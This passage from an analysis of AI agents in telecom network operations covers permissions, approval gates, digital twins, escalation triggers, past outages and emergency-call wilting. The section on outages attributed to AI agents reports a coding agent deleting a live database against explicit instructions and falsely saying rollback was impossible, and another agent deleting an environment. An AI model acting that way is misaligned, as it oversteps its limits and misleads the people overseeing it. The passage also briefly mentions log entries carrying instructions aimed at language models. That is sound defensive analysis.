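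Such permissions are cruder than a score but more dependable when the network is failing. An agent without a tool for restarting the core can't restart it, whatever score the gate gives the action and even if every validator has stopped responding. Arjun Nanjundappa, an engineer in Samsung's networks business, gives a similar example in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* (2026). An operator might let an agent modify one slice or restart one software function, so that a bad repair can't spread through the whole network.

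Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator, already uses narrow permissions for energy saving. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026) explain in *6G* that its system can only cut the active transmitters in a 4G cell from four to two and switch 5G cells off and on. The system forecasts traffic from data it collects every 15 minutes, reverses a change if performance drops and opens a ticket after repeated failures. TM Forum scored it 4.0 for part of an energy-saving scenario, but the validation covers the assessment method and supporting evidence, not the network's actual performance. A system like this is much less likely to cause the accident in Sharma's example, as long as a 4G cell still covers the area when the 5G cell is off. The authors work for Rakuten, so their account isn't independent.

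However, a permission applies regardless of circumstances. An agent with permission to restart a core function can do so even when the standby unit has failed. Without that permission, an outage that needs a restart has to wait for an engineer. An operator therefore still needs a gate, or a person, to check actions that are usually safe but occasionally disastrous.

There is also little evidence on how well permissions, gates and rollback work together. Bilal and colleagues found 13 agents that researchers or companies had evaluated on operational work. Eight could only read data, and the other five could propose changes or make limited ones. None of the evaluations covered the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Rollback is the part with the least evidence, though operators may rely on it to make an agent's mistakes tolerable.

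### Where operators and vendors want people

The NGMN Alliance involves people more directly in individual repairs than Sharma does. In its fault-management scenario, agents assess the risk of a repair and carry it out automatically, or with a person in or on the loop for high-risk steps. The Alliance also wants agents to have permissions only when they need them and to lose them when the task ends.

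The Alliance doesn't define "high-risk", though, and whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop matters a great deal for a core restart. A person on the loop can stop a series of antenna changes after the first few have gone badly. But a core restart may have no safe stopping point once it has begun, so someone who is only watching has little useful authority. For critical changes, the Alliance suggests an additional human approval or an automated certification step, so software could replace the person here too.

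KultureGeek, a French technology site, reported in October 2026 that AT&T keeps human validation for critical changes. This claim seems to come from the Reuters interview that CNA carried, but the controls listed there include human oversight of access to data, not of changes to the network. The interview also describes software that analyses trouble tickets and in some cases makes the repair automatically. The claim about critical changes may be true, but the evidence for it is weak.

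There is better evidence that AT&T has used human checks within longer tasks. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, said in Mobile World Live's *Operators call up agentic AI* (2025) that the company's chains of agents were not autonomous and included checkpoints with human oversight. He warned that without them, each step could add a few percentage points of error. If an agent is wrong 3% of the time at each of five steps, and any mistake spoils the result, the chain fails about 14% of the time. A person who catches an error after the second step prevents later agents from building on it. But Markus spoke eighteen months before the Reuters interview, and AT&T may have removed some of the checkpoints since.

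Human approval also depends on what the reviewer sees. Bilal and colleagues recommend a compact package with the proposed change, the conditions it relies on, the results of completed checks, a plan to try it first on a small part of the network, the triggers for rollback and links to the evidence. For a core restart, the most important item might be whether the standby unit is healthy and how recent that information is. An engineer who receives only the agent's explanation can judge how plausible it sounds but can't verify it.

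Nokia and Ericsson would move most human decisions to an earlier stage. Oguz Sunay, Nokia's technology chief for AI and autonomous networks, told Fierce Network that the aim is to "place human judgment where it creates the most value", which for him means governance and approval rather than every routine decision. Akhil Gokul of Ericsson similarly wants operators to set the goals, policies and permissions, and to keep authority over changes to the network.

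The argument for relying on a written policy is strong when the faults are familiar. An engineer who approves a restart at three in the morning may have only a few minutes and an incomplete set of alarms. The people who write a policy can spend weeks on it, consult core network specialists and test it against past outages. The policy then applies the same way on every shift, without sending reviewers so many requests that they stop reading them. Nokia and Ericsson sell the software that would follow these policies, so they also benefit commercially when operators require fewer approvals.

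A policy only works for situations that its writers foresaw and the agent can recognise. Suppose a policy allows an agent to restart a failed core function if the standby is healthy. If the standby has stopped reporting, the agent can't tell whether it is healthy. The policy then needs another rule for whether to act, wait or call someone, and in an emergency that rule may matter more than the original one. Terje Jensen, a security officer at the Norwegian operator Telenor, says in TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) that AI models can test very unlikely scenarios that a human tester would dismiss. He was talking about software flaws, but operators could try the same method to find gaps in their policies.

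The disagreement over approval may be smaller than it looks, because Sunay's wording allows people to approve exceptional actions, much like Deutsche Telekom's plan to keep human approval for critical changes. The industry has not yet agreed on which actions are critical, and Sharma's score shows how hard it is to decide that with a single number.

### Testing a repair on a digital twin

A gate can test an action on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before letting it through. This could reveal consequences that a score would not reflect and a reviewer would not notice. In *Driving autonomous network operations*, Carofiglio, d'Souza and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which the equipment maker Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom recreated a real outage. Swisscom had made a routine change to traffic routing on its live network after testing it in a physical laboratory.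 A missing configuration value sent traffic round in a loop, and customers lost service.

The two companies built a twin from Swisscom's inventory, configuration databases and live measurements, and asked a group of agents to examine the same change. One agent traced everything that depended on the two routers involved, and another wrote tests for the risks this revealed. A third copied the latest snapshot of the network, applied the change to the copy and ran the tests, partly with a tool that can prove whether a configuration is logically sound. The change failed the tests, and a corrected version passed.

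The trial shows that a twin can catch an error a good laboratory missed. But it used only one change, whose result was already known, and the account, which Cisco co-wrote, doesn't give the number of harmless changes the system would have rejected. Engineers had also planned the change for a working network, with a recent snapshot to copy.

In an outage, the twin's snapshot may be wrong. A twin combines the network's configuration, which is stored in databases and changes fairly slowly, with its current state, which comes from a constant stream of measurements. If the fault cuts off those measurements, the configuration may still be correct, but the state stays frozen at the last report. A standby unit that failed along with the link would still look healthy, so the twin could approve a restart that takes down the last working part of the core. A cell that reports no traffic might be idle,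 or it might be carrying emergency calls while its measurements fail to arrive. In Sharma's example, the rule-based validator approved the shutdown because it detected no load.

The twin may also predict phone behavior poorly. When a core comes back, millions of phones may try to register at once, and a model based on ordinary days has little data about that. Bilal and colleagues point out that making changes in the wrong order can put the network into an unsafe state, even if the final configuration is sound. They also warn that a passed check guarantees only the properties it tested, and only if the evidence was up to date.

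Soldani and colleagues propose a stricter rule for stale data. In their design, an action with a large potential impact must go through a synchronised twin where the task can be simulated. The operator sets limits on how old the twin's data may be and how far they may differ from the real network. The gate refuses the action if the data exceed a limit or if it can't tell whether they do. Sharma's gate, by contrast, passes a check when nobody has set a limit. Rakuten hasn't yet tested these safeguards by deliberately introducing faults.

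Refusing to act on old data would prevent the mistaken restart, but a large outage is likely to make much of the data old at once. The gate might then block most repairs until an engineer arrived. Soldani and colleagues allow one exception, for actions that contain the damage and that people have authorised beforehand. This seems sensible for small actions whose safety doesn't depend on current data, such as stopping an agent from making more changes, but a core restart would rarely meet those conditions.

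A twin is probably more useful before an outage than during one. Engineers can use it to rehearse a restart with the standby working, with the standby failed and with half the measurements missing, and record which repairs are safe in each case. Those results remain available even if the outage cuts off live data. The agent would still have to work out which of the rehearsed situations, if any, it was facing.

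## Recognising a fault the agent should not handle alone

An agent with permission to restart part of the core needs a reliable way to tell when its diagnosis may be wrong. Three large outages between 2023 and 2025 show how hard that can be. In each, automatic functions caused or spread the failure, and engineers had to finish the repair. These functions followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, so the outages don't show how well agents perform. But an agent sent to repair them would have faced the same misleading evidence.

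### Optus: a safety limit on 90 routers

Optus lost its mobile, fixed-line and internet services across Australia at 4.05 am on 8 November 2023, affecting about 10.2 million subscribers. According to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*, the trigger was a routine software upgrade at an internet exchange belonging to Singtel, Optus's parent company. The upgrade took one link out of use, and traffic moved to another link with a different configuration. A surge of routing information, the lists of addresses that tell routers where to send traffic, then spread through Optus's network. Almost 90 routers disconnected themselves when the surge exceeded their preset limit on how much routing information they would accept.

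A limit that disconnects a router before it overloads makes sense when other routers can carry its traffic. At Optus, the same surge pushed the backup routers to their limits, so they disconnected too. Optus described the limits as default settings in a submission quoted in iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. Its chief executive told senators that her team hadn't known about the failsafe. Cisco, which made the routers, said they had performed as configured. An agent that compared each router with its intended configuration would probably have found nothing wrong.

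Optus's network team was fully engaged by 4.37 am but didn't begin the reboots that restored service until 10.30, almost six and a half hours into the outage. Staff had to reboot about 100 devices across 14 locations. More than half of the network's sites were working again by noon, and Optus declared the outage over at 4 pm, after almost 12 hours in which at least 2,697 emergency calls failed. A government review later recommended that operators keep remote access to their management tools when the core network fails.

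### AT&T: a correct repair and ten more hours

AT&T's outage on 22 February 2024 began with human error. *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), published by the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes how one employee misconfigured a new piece of equipment and another added it to the live network at 2.42 am, during routine maintenance. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration first, but nobody did.

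Equipment further along lacked the controls to contain the error and passed it on. Three minutes after the change, the network automatically entered "protect mode", which was meant to stop the error from spreading. This cut off the masts from the systems that handle calls and 5G data, and disconnected every phone. The outage affected more than 125 million registered devices and blocked over 25,000 calls to 911, the US emergency number.

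Engineers took nearly two hours to remove the faulty equipment. That was the right repair, but full recovery took about ten hours more, because registration requests from all the phones at once overwhelmed the systems that admit them to the network. Engineers turned off access to congested systems and rebooted equipment. Registrations returned to normal at 12.30 pm, though some calls kept failing into the afternoon. The FCC criticised AT&T for setting up protect mode without preparing for the rush of registrations that would follow.

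In a later notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), the regulator judged that AT&T could probably have prevented the outage or reduced its effects by following practices the industry had known for about a decade, such as testing a change before and after making it. An agent might have rolled back the change faster, since the change came only three minutes before the failure, but it would also have needed to notice that the rollback hadn't restored service.

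### AWS: automation that could not repair itself

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an unusually detailed account of automation disabling itself, although AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business and doesn't run a phone network. The failure began in DNS, the directory that converts internet names into numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces plans, which are new versions of the directory entries for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

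On the night of 19 October 2025, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the database's main entry point in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to correct the system by hand.

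The addresses disappeared at 11.48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2.25 am, but by then another program had lost contact with many of the physical servers it managed. It tried to reconnect to all of them, but the attempts timed out and it queued more, so it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work at 4.14 am and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues.

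Later that morning, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service because the network settings for new servers hadn't yet arrived. Engineers fixed this at 9.36 am by switching off the automatic response to those checks. AWS says the whole event ended at 2.20 pm, fourteen and a half hours after it began.

| Outage | Automatic function that failed or spread the fault | First effective repair | Time to that repair | Time to recovery |
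|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optus | Routers disconnected at a preset limit | Reboots began | 6 h 25 min | About 12 h |
| AT&T | Protect mode disconnected all phones | Removal of faulty equipment | Nearly 2 h | Over 12 h |
| AWS | DNS programs deleted the active plan | DNS entries restored | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |

In both the AT&T and AWS outages, more than four-fifths of the outage came after engineers had fixed the original fault, so an agent that stopped monitoring the network once it had repaired the cause would have missed most of the emergency.

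In these failures, the automatic functions did their damage within minutes, so calling a person sooner wouldn't have prevented them. Prevention requires limits on the automation, such as the cap AWS is adding on how much capacity its software can remove when health checks fail. Escalation can still stop an agent from making a bad situation worse and bring in the right engineers earlier.

### Conflicting causes and low confidence

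Engineers can turn the patterns in these outages into escalation triggers, meaning measurable conditions under which an agent must stop making risky changes and call a person. A separate program should check for these conditions, because an agent that has confidently misread a fault may also conclude there is no reason to call.

One trigger for calling a person is disagreement between the agents for different domains. To measure it, the program translates each agent's answer into a piece of equipment and a time, then checks whether the answers match. At Optus, a RAN agent might have reported unreachable masts while an agent for the links between sites reported missing routers. A map of which equipment depends on which would reconcile these answers by showing that the missing routers explain the unreachable masts. If the map can't reconcile the answers, the agents should call someone. In the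 NGMN Alliance's example, a supervising agent settles the disagreement by choosing one answer. That is reasonable for one customer's ticket, but in a wide outage it would discard a sign that neither agent can explain the whole outage.

Agents that share a language model or faulty measurements may also agree on a wrong cause, as Sharma's validators might. Bilal and colleagues argue that language models should complement, rather than replace, older methods that trace faults through a dependency graph. Such a method could provide a second diagnosis free of the model's biases, though faulty measurements would still lead to errors.

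Low confidence is hard to measure. The program can ask the agent for a probability, but that is only as reliable as the agent's judgement of its own accuracy. The program can also run the diagnosis ten times and count how often the same cause comes back, but this measures consistency, so an agent that misreads an alarm the same way every time will still get a high confidence score.

A better test is for the program to check the record of the agent's queries, which Bilal and colleagues call an evidence trace, for anything that could have ruled out its diagnosis. If a radio unit seems to have hung, for example, the relevant evidence might be the state of the fibre link behind it. An agent that never checked the link must do so or escalate, however high its stated confidence. This test can also miss a bad diagnosis, because it only covers alternative causes that someone has thought of, and nobody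 at Optus had thought of the routers' failsafe.

### Missing data, failed repairs and widespread alarms

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that equipment sends to the operator, and missing telemetry is easy to count. If 1,000 masts should report every minute and 400 have stopped, the agent has 60% of its usual evidence. The age of the data matters too. In the AWS failure, the delayed Enactor checked only at the start that its plan was current. A program that guards an agent has to check the age of the data again immediately before the change, since an agent that spends three minutes on analysis may otherwise act on evidence at least three minutes old.

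Neither measure catches data that are recent but wrong. During the AWS outage, the company's customer support site moved to another region as designed. Engineers had built the site to bypass its account system if requests to that system failed, but the system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate users. The program also needs to compare measurements that should agree, such as a mast's count of calls and the core's count for the same mast.

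A failed or reversed repair is probably the most useful trigger for involving a person, because the program can detect it without knowing the cause of the fault. The program counts the agent's repair attempts and checks whether service has returned, for example by measuring the share of phones that can register and complete a call. In the AT&T outage, checking only whether the earlier configuration had been restored would have recorded success about ten hours before service returned.

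A single check can also mislead if it runs at the wrong moment. AWS's health checks alternated between failing and passing, so one passing check would have suggested that the fault was gone. The program can require service to stay normal for, say, 15 minutes before treating a fault as fixed. It also has to link successive tickets for the same fault, or each repair attempt will look like the first. A low limit on attempts matters because retries can do harm, as they did when AWS's server manager kept adding to its own queue. An agent that kept restarting a core function could disconnect phones that had only just registered.

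Alarms across several domains suggest a shared cause outside any one agent's area. The program can count the domains with an unusual number of alarms in the same five minutes. But this count can miss a serious fault, because alarm-grouping software may already have merged hundreds of alarms into one, and a failure confined to the core can affect a whole country while setting off few alarms elsewhere. An estimate of how many customers have lost service is a better way to detect a core failure. Slow failures are harder to catch with any threshold. For example, AWS's server manager gradually lost contact with its servers over more than two and a half hours, while servers that were already running kept working.

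### Broken tools and suspected attacks

An agent's own platform can fail during an outage. AWS ran three Enactors so that the others could continue if one failed, but a single deleted plan stopped all three from making updates. Engineers also had to repair internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

Engineers usually watch for such a fault with a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals while it is running. Heartbeats don't prove that the agent can still change anything, and the Enactors could have kept sending them all night. A stronger test has the agent make a harmless change to a spare piece of equipment every few minutes, while a separate system checks that the change took effect. If the check fails, the separate system calls an engineer, because a broken agent may be unable to report its own failure. This doesn't test the agent's judgement, which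 can be poor even when all its tools work.

A suspected attack needs a person even if the agent has a plausible repair. An attacker may be counting on that repair, and a restart can erase evidence of how the attacker got in. Possible signs of an attack include configuration changes with no matching work order, logins from unusual places, and log entries that contain instructions aimed at a language model. Bilal and colleagues list malicious instructions and tampered evidence among the threats to these agents. An attacker who uses a real engineer's account during planned maintenance may produce none of these signs, and one who can alter the telemetry may hide the attack from both the agent and the program.

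An agent is also likely to mistake an accident for an attack, because the two can look alike for hours. Optus didn't say it was "pretty confident" that it hadn't suffered a cyberattack until 10.20 am, more than six hours into the outage. Australia's Department of Home Affairs stayed involved throughout the day because it couldn't rule one out. An agent would hardly have ruled one out sooner, so a sudden national failure with no known cause is reason enough to call security staff, even though most such calls will turn out to be unnecessary.

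### The cost of calling too often

Every trigger will sometimes fire for a fault that the agent could have handled. Suppose that each of the seven triggers fires wrongly for 2% of routine faults, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fires for a given routine fault is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. An operator with 1,000 routine faults a week would then get about 130 unnecessary calls, or 19 a day. Engineers who receive that many may start dismissing calls, including those about faults that the agent should not handle alone.

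Stricter thresholds reduce the number of calls but miss more real emergencies. A sensible compromise is to vary the thresholds with the number of customers affected. The agent might wait for two warning signs before calling an engineer about a single failed mast, but one is enough when a city has lost service, since an unnecessary call takes only a few minutes of the engineer's time. The agent can keep collecting evidence in the meantime.

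Most of the seven triggers depend on telemetry, so a fault that stops one from working may stop several. They therefore give less protection than seven independent triggers, which would together miss fewer than one in 100 dangerous misdiagnoses if each caught half. An operator can reduce the risk of a shared failure with at least one measurement from outside the system, such as test phones in each city that attempt a call every minute.

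### HANA on a 5G core

How often an agent needs to call for help depends on how well it diagnoses faults. In *From Automated to Autonomous*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system of agents called HANA on a 5G core. Several of these researchers work for AsiaInfo, a Chinese company that sells software to telecom operators.

HANA has one route for long-term planning and a faster one for urgent faults. On the fast route, a coordinating agent receives an alarm, searches a shared memory for similar past faults and makes a preliminary diagnosis. It passes the diagnosis to a self-healing agent, which plans the repair, carries it out and pauses less urgent work until the fault is gone. In one example, a core function ran out of connections to other functions. The agent found that the limit was 100, while past cases suggested 1,000. It raised the limit, reloaded the configuration and kept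 monitoring.

Wu and colleagues compared HANA with manual repair and with a script that runs a fixed sequence of checks. The table gives the total repair time in minutes for the three faults they tested. The AMF is the core function that registers phones and tracks their location.

| Fault | Manual | Script | HANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMF unreachable | 36 | 17 | 5 |
| Too few connections between core functions | 14 | 7 | 3 |
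| Session capacity nearly full | 21 | 16 | 12 |

The paper's headline figure, an 86% reduction in repair time, compares HANA with manual repair for the AMF fault. Across all three faults, HANA took 20 minutes in total, compared with 71 minutes by hand (a 72% reduction) and 40 minutes with the script. Almost all of HANA's advantage comes from faster analysis, which took 3 minutes for the AMF fault instead of 30 by hand. Adding session capacity took 10 minutes whichever method found the problem. Wu and colleagues describe the fast route as working within milliseconds, but the shortest repair they report took 3 minutes.

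These times would matter a great deal in a real outage if HANA achieved them reliably. However, Wu and colleagues don't give the number of trials, the share of correct diagnoses or the number of harmful repairs. HANA's method relies on finding a similar case in memory, and they tested it only on known types of fault in a single domain. None of the three tests resembles the simultaneous loss of 90 routers, and Wu and colleagues leave coordination across domains to future work.

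The connection example shows how a familiar alarm might mislead such a system. Connections can run out because the limit is too low or because millions of phones are trying to register at once, as happened at AT&T. In the second case, raising the limit might just move the overload to the next system. An agent that matched the alarm to past cases of a low limit could choose the wrong repair with high confidence.

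Wu and colleagues criticise the script for wasting time on irrelevant checks and eventually stopping for a person to intervene. This criticism is fair when the fault is familiar, but stopping is the right response to a fault the software doesn't recognise. They don't describe any condition under which HANA itself would hand a fault to an engineer.

### Benchmarks from cloud computing

Cloud researchers have tested agents on larger sets of faults. In OpenRCA, a benchmark published in 2025, an agent must use the records of 335 past failures in three large software systems to work out when, where and why each failure began. The best agent in the original paper solved about 11% of the cases. In ITBench, from a team led by IBM, agents must repair faults in running software. Agents tested for its first release resolved about 14% of the reliability scenarios. The best agent initially solved about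 59% of the tasks in Microsoft's AIOpsLab, which also includes easier ones such as detecting that something is wrong.

AI companies have replaced the models behind these scores several times since, so current agents probably do much better. The scores also depend heavily on the task, so none of them is a reliable estimate of a telecom agent's error rate. AIOpsLab and ITBench mostly use faults that researchers deliberately introduce into fairly small systems whose monitoring still works. Even a perfect score would not show how an agent copes when the monitoring fails along with the network.

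The wider survey by Bilal and colleagues likewise found stronger evidence for using agents to diagnose faults than for letting them change a live network. Given this evidence, an operator could reasonably let an agent investigate a national outage but require an engineer to approve the restart.

### Confidence on unfamiliar faults

A confidence threshold is useful only if an agent is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the diagnoses it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Wu and colleagues report no confidence figures for HANA. Bilal and colleagues think evaluations of agents should measure calibration, among other things.

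Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration in an emergency. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in every diagnosis. In a year it handles 980 routine faults and diagnoses 931 of them correctly, which is 95%. It also handles 20 unfamiliar faults and gets 6 right, or 30%. Overall it is right in 937 cases out of 1,000, or 93.7%, which is close to the 95% it stated. But if the operator had told it to escalate whenever its confidence fell below 90%, it wouldn't have escalated any of the 14 unfamiliar faults it got wrong.

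To find this weakness, an operator has to test unfamiliar faults separately. The operator could remove every AMF failure from an agent's memory and then simulate one, or replay the records of a past outage with some of the telemetry missing. The operator should record how often the agent's diagnosis is right and how often the agent escalates when it is wrong. An agent that solves 60% of unfamiliar faults and calls a person for the rest may be safer than one that solves 80% and confidently makes a bad repair in the other 20%.

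Such tests are also limited because engineers can remove only faults they know about, and an agent's language model may have been trained on accounts of a famous outage. A correct diagnosis of the Optus failure would then depend partly on memory.

### Outages attributed to AI agents

AI agents have damaged live systems, though the best-known cases come from software development. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was trying it out, even though he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible, but he used one to recover the data. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted the database.

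The cause of a later incident at Amazon is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically overly broad access permissions, and called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence. The two explanations are partly compatible. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but according to the newspaper, the agent chose to delete the environment. This incident is separate from the October 2025 outage, which AWS attributes to its conventional DNS programs.

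Tighter permissions would probably have prevented both deletions, but escalation triggers might not have, because a single deletion can do all its damage before any repair fails or alarm sounds.

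## Emergency calls and the choice of whom to disconnect

When an engineer takes over during a national outage, deciding whether to switch off masts may be more urgent than the repair. Many people calling an ambulance could get through on a competitor's network, but their phones stay connected to the failed one. Switching off its masts can therefore help emergency callers, though it also ends any service those masts still provide. An agent could do this in seconds, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

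### From the phone to the answering centre

A phone checks each dialled number against a stored list of emergency numbers, such as 911, 999, 112 and 000, and marks the call as an emergency if the number matches. The mast gives a marked call priority over ordinary traffic and passes it to the core network, where a function that handles only emergency calls estimates the caller's location and chooses an answering centre. A gateway then passes the call to the network that serves that centre.

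In the United States, an emergency call generally goes straight to a local centre. In Britain, BT's operators answer first and then transfer the caller to the police, fire or ambulance service. Australia has a similar arrangement for 000, known as Triple Zero, where Telstra, the largest telecoms company, answers. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026), people made 14.6 million Triple Zero calls in 2025 and Telstra answered 11.7 million. Misdials and calls that the caller ended account for much of the difference.

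Emergency calls use some of their own functions and routes, so they can fail while ordinary calls work. An agent that tests a repair by placing only ordinary calls would miss such a failure.

If a phone can't find its own network, it looks for any other network with a usable signal and connects to it for emergency calls only, which engineers call camping on. A definition in Australia's Federal Register of Legislation (2025) describes camp-on as a function that the phone initiates. The failed network can't hand the phone over to a competitor, so it can only stop transmitting so that the phone looks for another network.

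A mast with power keeps transmitting even after someone cuts its link to the core. Nearby phones still detect their own network, show a good signal and stay connected to it. When someone dials for help, the phone sends the call to a mast that can't pass it on. The phone must then wait for a timer to run out before it tries again, and it may try the same network first. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that this behaviour depends on the phone, on timers in the network and on how the two interact. A caller who hears forty seconds of silence may well hang up and redial, which starts the wait again.

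iTnews' *Samsung triple zero firmware issue set to grow as inquiry nears* reports that some older Samsung phones can't make emergency calls when only Vodafone's newer network is available, because their software ties them to a 3G network that Vodafone has closed. Operators told the Department of Infrastructure that they would have to block about 49,000 of these phones because no update could fix them.

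### Wilting a mast

Operators can free a trapped phone by wilting the mast, which means switching off its signal so that the phone searches for another network. Australian operators have had to do this since 1 November 2025 when a mast loses all connection to its core and can't carry emergency calls, according to *Access to the emergency call service during network outages* by ACMA, Australia's communications regulator. The rule exempts masts connected to more than one operator's core if another core will take the emergency calls.

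The rule follows the Optus outage of 2023, in which 3G masts kept transmitting after the core network had failed. The Australian Government's *Improving the governance and performance of Triple Zero* calls this the main cause of the emergency-call failures that day.

A mast can wilt, or turn off its transmitters, without help from a control room. It sends regular test messages to the core and wilts if no reply comes for a set time. Automatic shutdown is useful because the fault that disconnects a mast from the core may also prevent engineers from switching it off remotely. The mast starts transmitting again only after replies have resumed and stayed steady for a while. Otherwise, an unreliable link would make it switch on and off repeatedly, and phones would keep moving between networks.

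The main reason to make this automatic is time. Telstra answered about 22 Triple Zero calls a minute in 2025. If an operator that carries a quarter of them loses its core, five or six callers a minute are at risk, and waiting 15 minutes for an engineer's approval exposes more than 80. The engineer would also have little to add, because a mast with no link to any core provides no service that a disconnection could interrupt. In the earlier rule on acting or asking, L is close to zero and h is very high.

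That holds only if the mast has lost the core. If an error in the test messages made a healthy mast appear isolated, the mast would cut off everyone using it. One such mistake in a city would do little harm, but an operator installs the same software on thousands of masts, and a bad update could wilt them all. In 2025, AWS's health checks similarly withdrew working equipment. Operators don't seem to publish how often masts wilt by mistake, so outsiders can't compare this risk with the minutes saved.

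Several precautions would reduce this risk without adding much delay. A mast could test its links to two separate parts of the core and wilt only if both fail. Engineers could install new wilting software on a few masts first. Limiting how many masts may wilt at once is more doubtful, because they must all wilt if the core really fails.

### When the network half works

Telstra's outage of 8 July 2026 was a much harder case. A clock server in Melbourne set its date back to 2006 after technicians replaced part of it, and the wrong date spread through the network. The network then rejected 40 to 50% of calls, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million-user outage*. Australia's wilting rule didn't apply because masts still had their links to the core and around half of calls went through.

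Should Telstra have wilted them anyway? The answer depends on how many callers could reach another network. Let s be the share of emergency calls that the damaged network still connects, and c the share of callers within range of another network. For a caller in range whose own network fails, let f be the chance of getting through on the other network while the masts still transmit, and g the chance once they are off. The share of emergency calls that succeed is then

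masts on: s + (1 − s) × c × f

masts off: c × g

Suppose f is 50% and g is 95%. These are guesses, as is the range of other networks in the table, but the 55% is close to the share of all calls that Telstra's network was accepting.

| Place and fault | Still connected (s) | In range of another network (c) | Success with masts on | Success with masts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, core lost | 0% | 90% | 45% | 86% |
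| Town, half working | 55% | 90% | 75% | 86% |
| Remote area, core lost | 0% | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| Remote area, half working | 55% | 30% | 62% | 29% |

Wilting helps emergency callers in both places when the core has failed completely. When the network half works, wilting helps callers in the town but more than halves their chances of getting through in the remote area. With these values, wilting breaks even when the network still connects 74% of emergency calls in the town and 16% in the remote area, so a single national threshold would be wrong in some places.

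The calculation also leaves out everyone who isn't calling an emergency number. In the half-working town, wilting would connect about ten more emergency calls in every hundred but end all ordinary calls and data, since a phone camped on another network can make only emergency calls. Families couldn't reach each other, and some businesses would stop. IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update* reports that Australia's rail track operator had already halted trains on 8 July because its drivers depend on Telstra's 4G network.

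An agent could estimate s from call records and c from coverage maps, and recommend which areas to wilt. It would have much less evidence for f, which depends on the mix of handsets and on the fault. On the first day, Telstra said that some failed calls had switched to competitors and "some didn't", according to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Leaves Triple‑Zero Callers Stranded As PM Labels Failure 'Deeply Concerning'*. A person should probably make this decision, because it takes working service away from one group to help another and relies on weak estimates.

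### Optus, September 2025

The Optus outage of 18 September 2025 was stranger still, because ordinary calls kept working. Optus's board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former director of NBN Co. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) quotes the review's main findings and criticises its method.

Nokia, which works on Optus's network under contract, was upgrading 18 firewalls, which filter traffic between parts of a network. The first 15 upgrades went well. Work on the sixteenth began at around 12.30 am. The engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall first as a precaution. However, nobody had diverted the traffic that normally passed through it. Ordinary calls moved to another route automatically, but emergency calls did not.

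Critical Comms' *Optus updates* reports that Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, at first said earlier upgrades had begun by diverting calls and that this step had apparently been missed. The review found that nobody had isolated the equipment in the six previous upgrades of this type of firewall, so no diversion had been needed. For reasons the review couldn't establish, Nokia had chosen a 2022 procedure that lacked the diversion step, and three Nokia engineers had checked it without noticing the omission.

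Optus's records listed the firewall as low risk, and the change request gave its impact as none. An approval gate would have used the same records. Under Sharma's score, an autonomous agent's isolation of one firewall serving ordinary mobile traffic would get 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 9 points, assuming the agent could reverse the step at once. Recording the firewall correctly as part of the emergency service would raise the score to 12. Both scores are in the High band, so one validator's approval would be enough for either.

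The failure lasted almost 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. According to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*, 455 of 605 Triple Zero calls appear not to have connected. It isn't fully clear why so few phones moved to another network. Optus had reduced the time limit for connecting an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, to help a Google phone that had trouble retrying. Other operators used 150 to 600 seconds. The review found no other significant difference between Optus's network and theirs, and Optus has since returned to 600 seconds.

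Wilting the masts would have released these phones, but it would also have ended ordinary service across much of the country. Even the rule that took effect six weeks later wouldn't have required it, because the masts were still connected to the core. Once someone knew about the fault, putting the firewall back into service or diverting the calls was a far better remedy.

### Fourteen hours without an alarm

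Two alerts went off during the upgrade, one at Nokia and one at Optus. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a side effect of the work. Optus's staff opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the upgrade was the cause, but neither company investigated further. The engineers who checked the upgrade afterward didn't notice that more calls were failing.

Optus also monitored only the national total of Triple Zero calls, which hid a regional failure. Telstra's answering centre didn't notice the outage either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. A call that fails inside Optus's network never reaches the centre. At the average rate for 2025, people across Australia would make about 23,000 Triple Zero calls in 14 hours, so the 455 missing calls were about 2% of that total.

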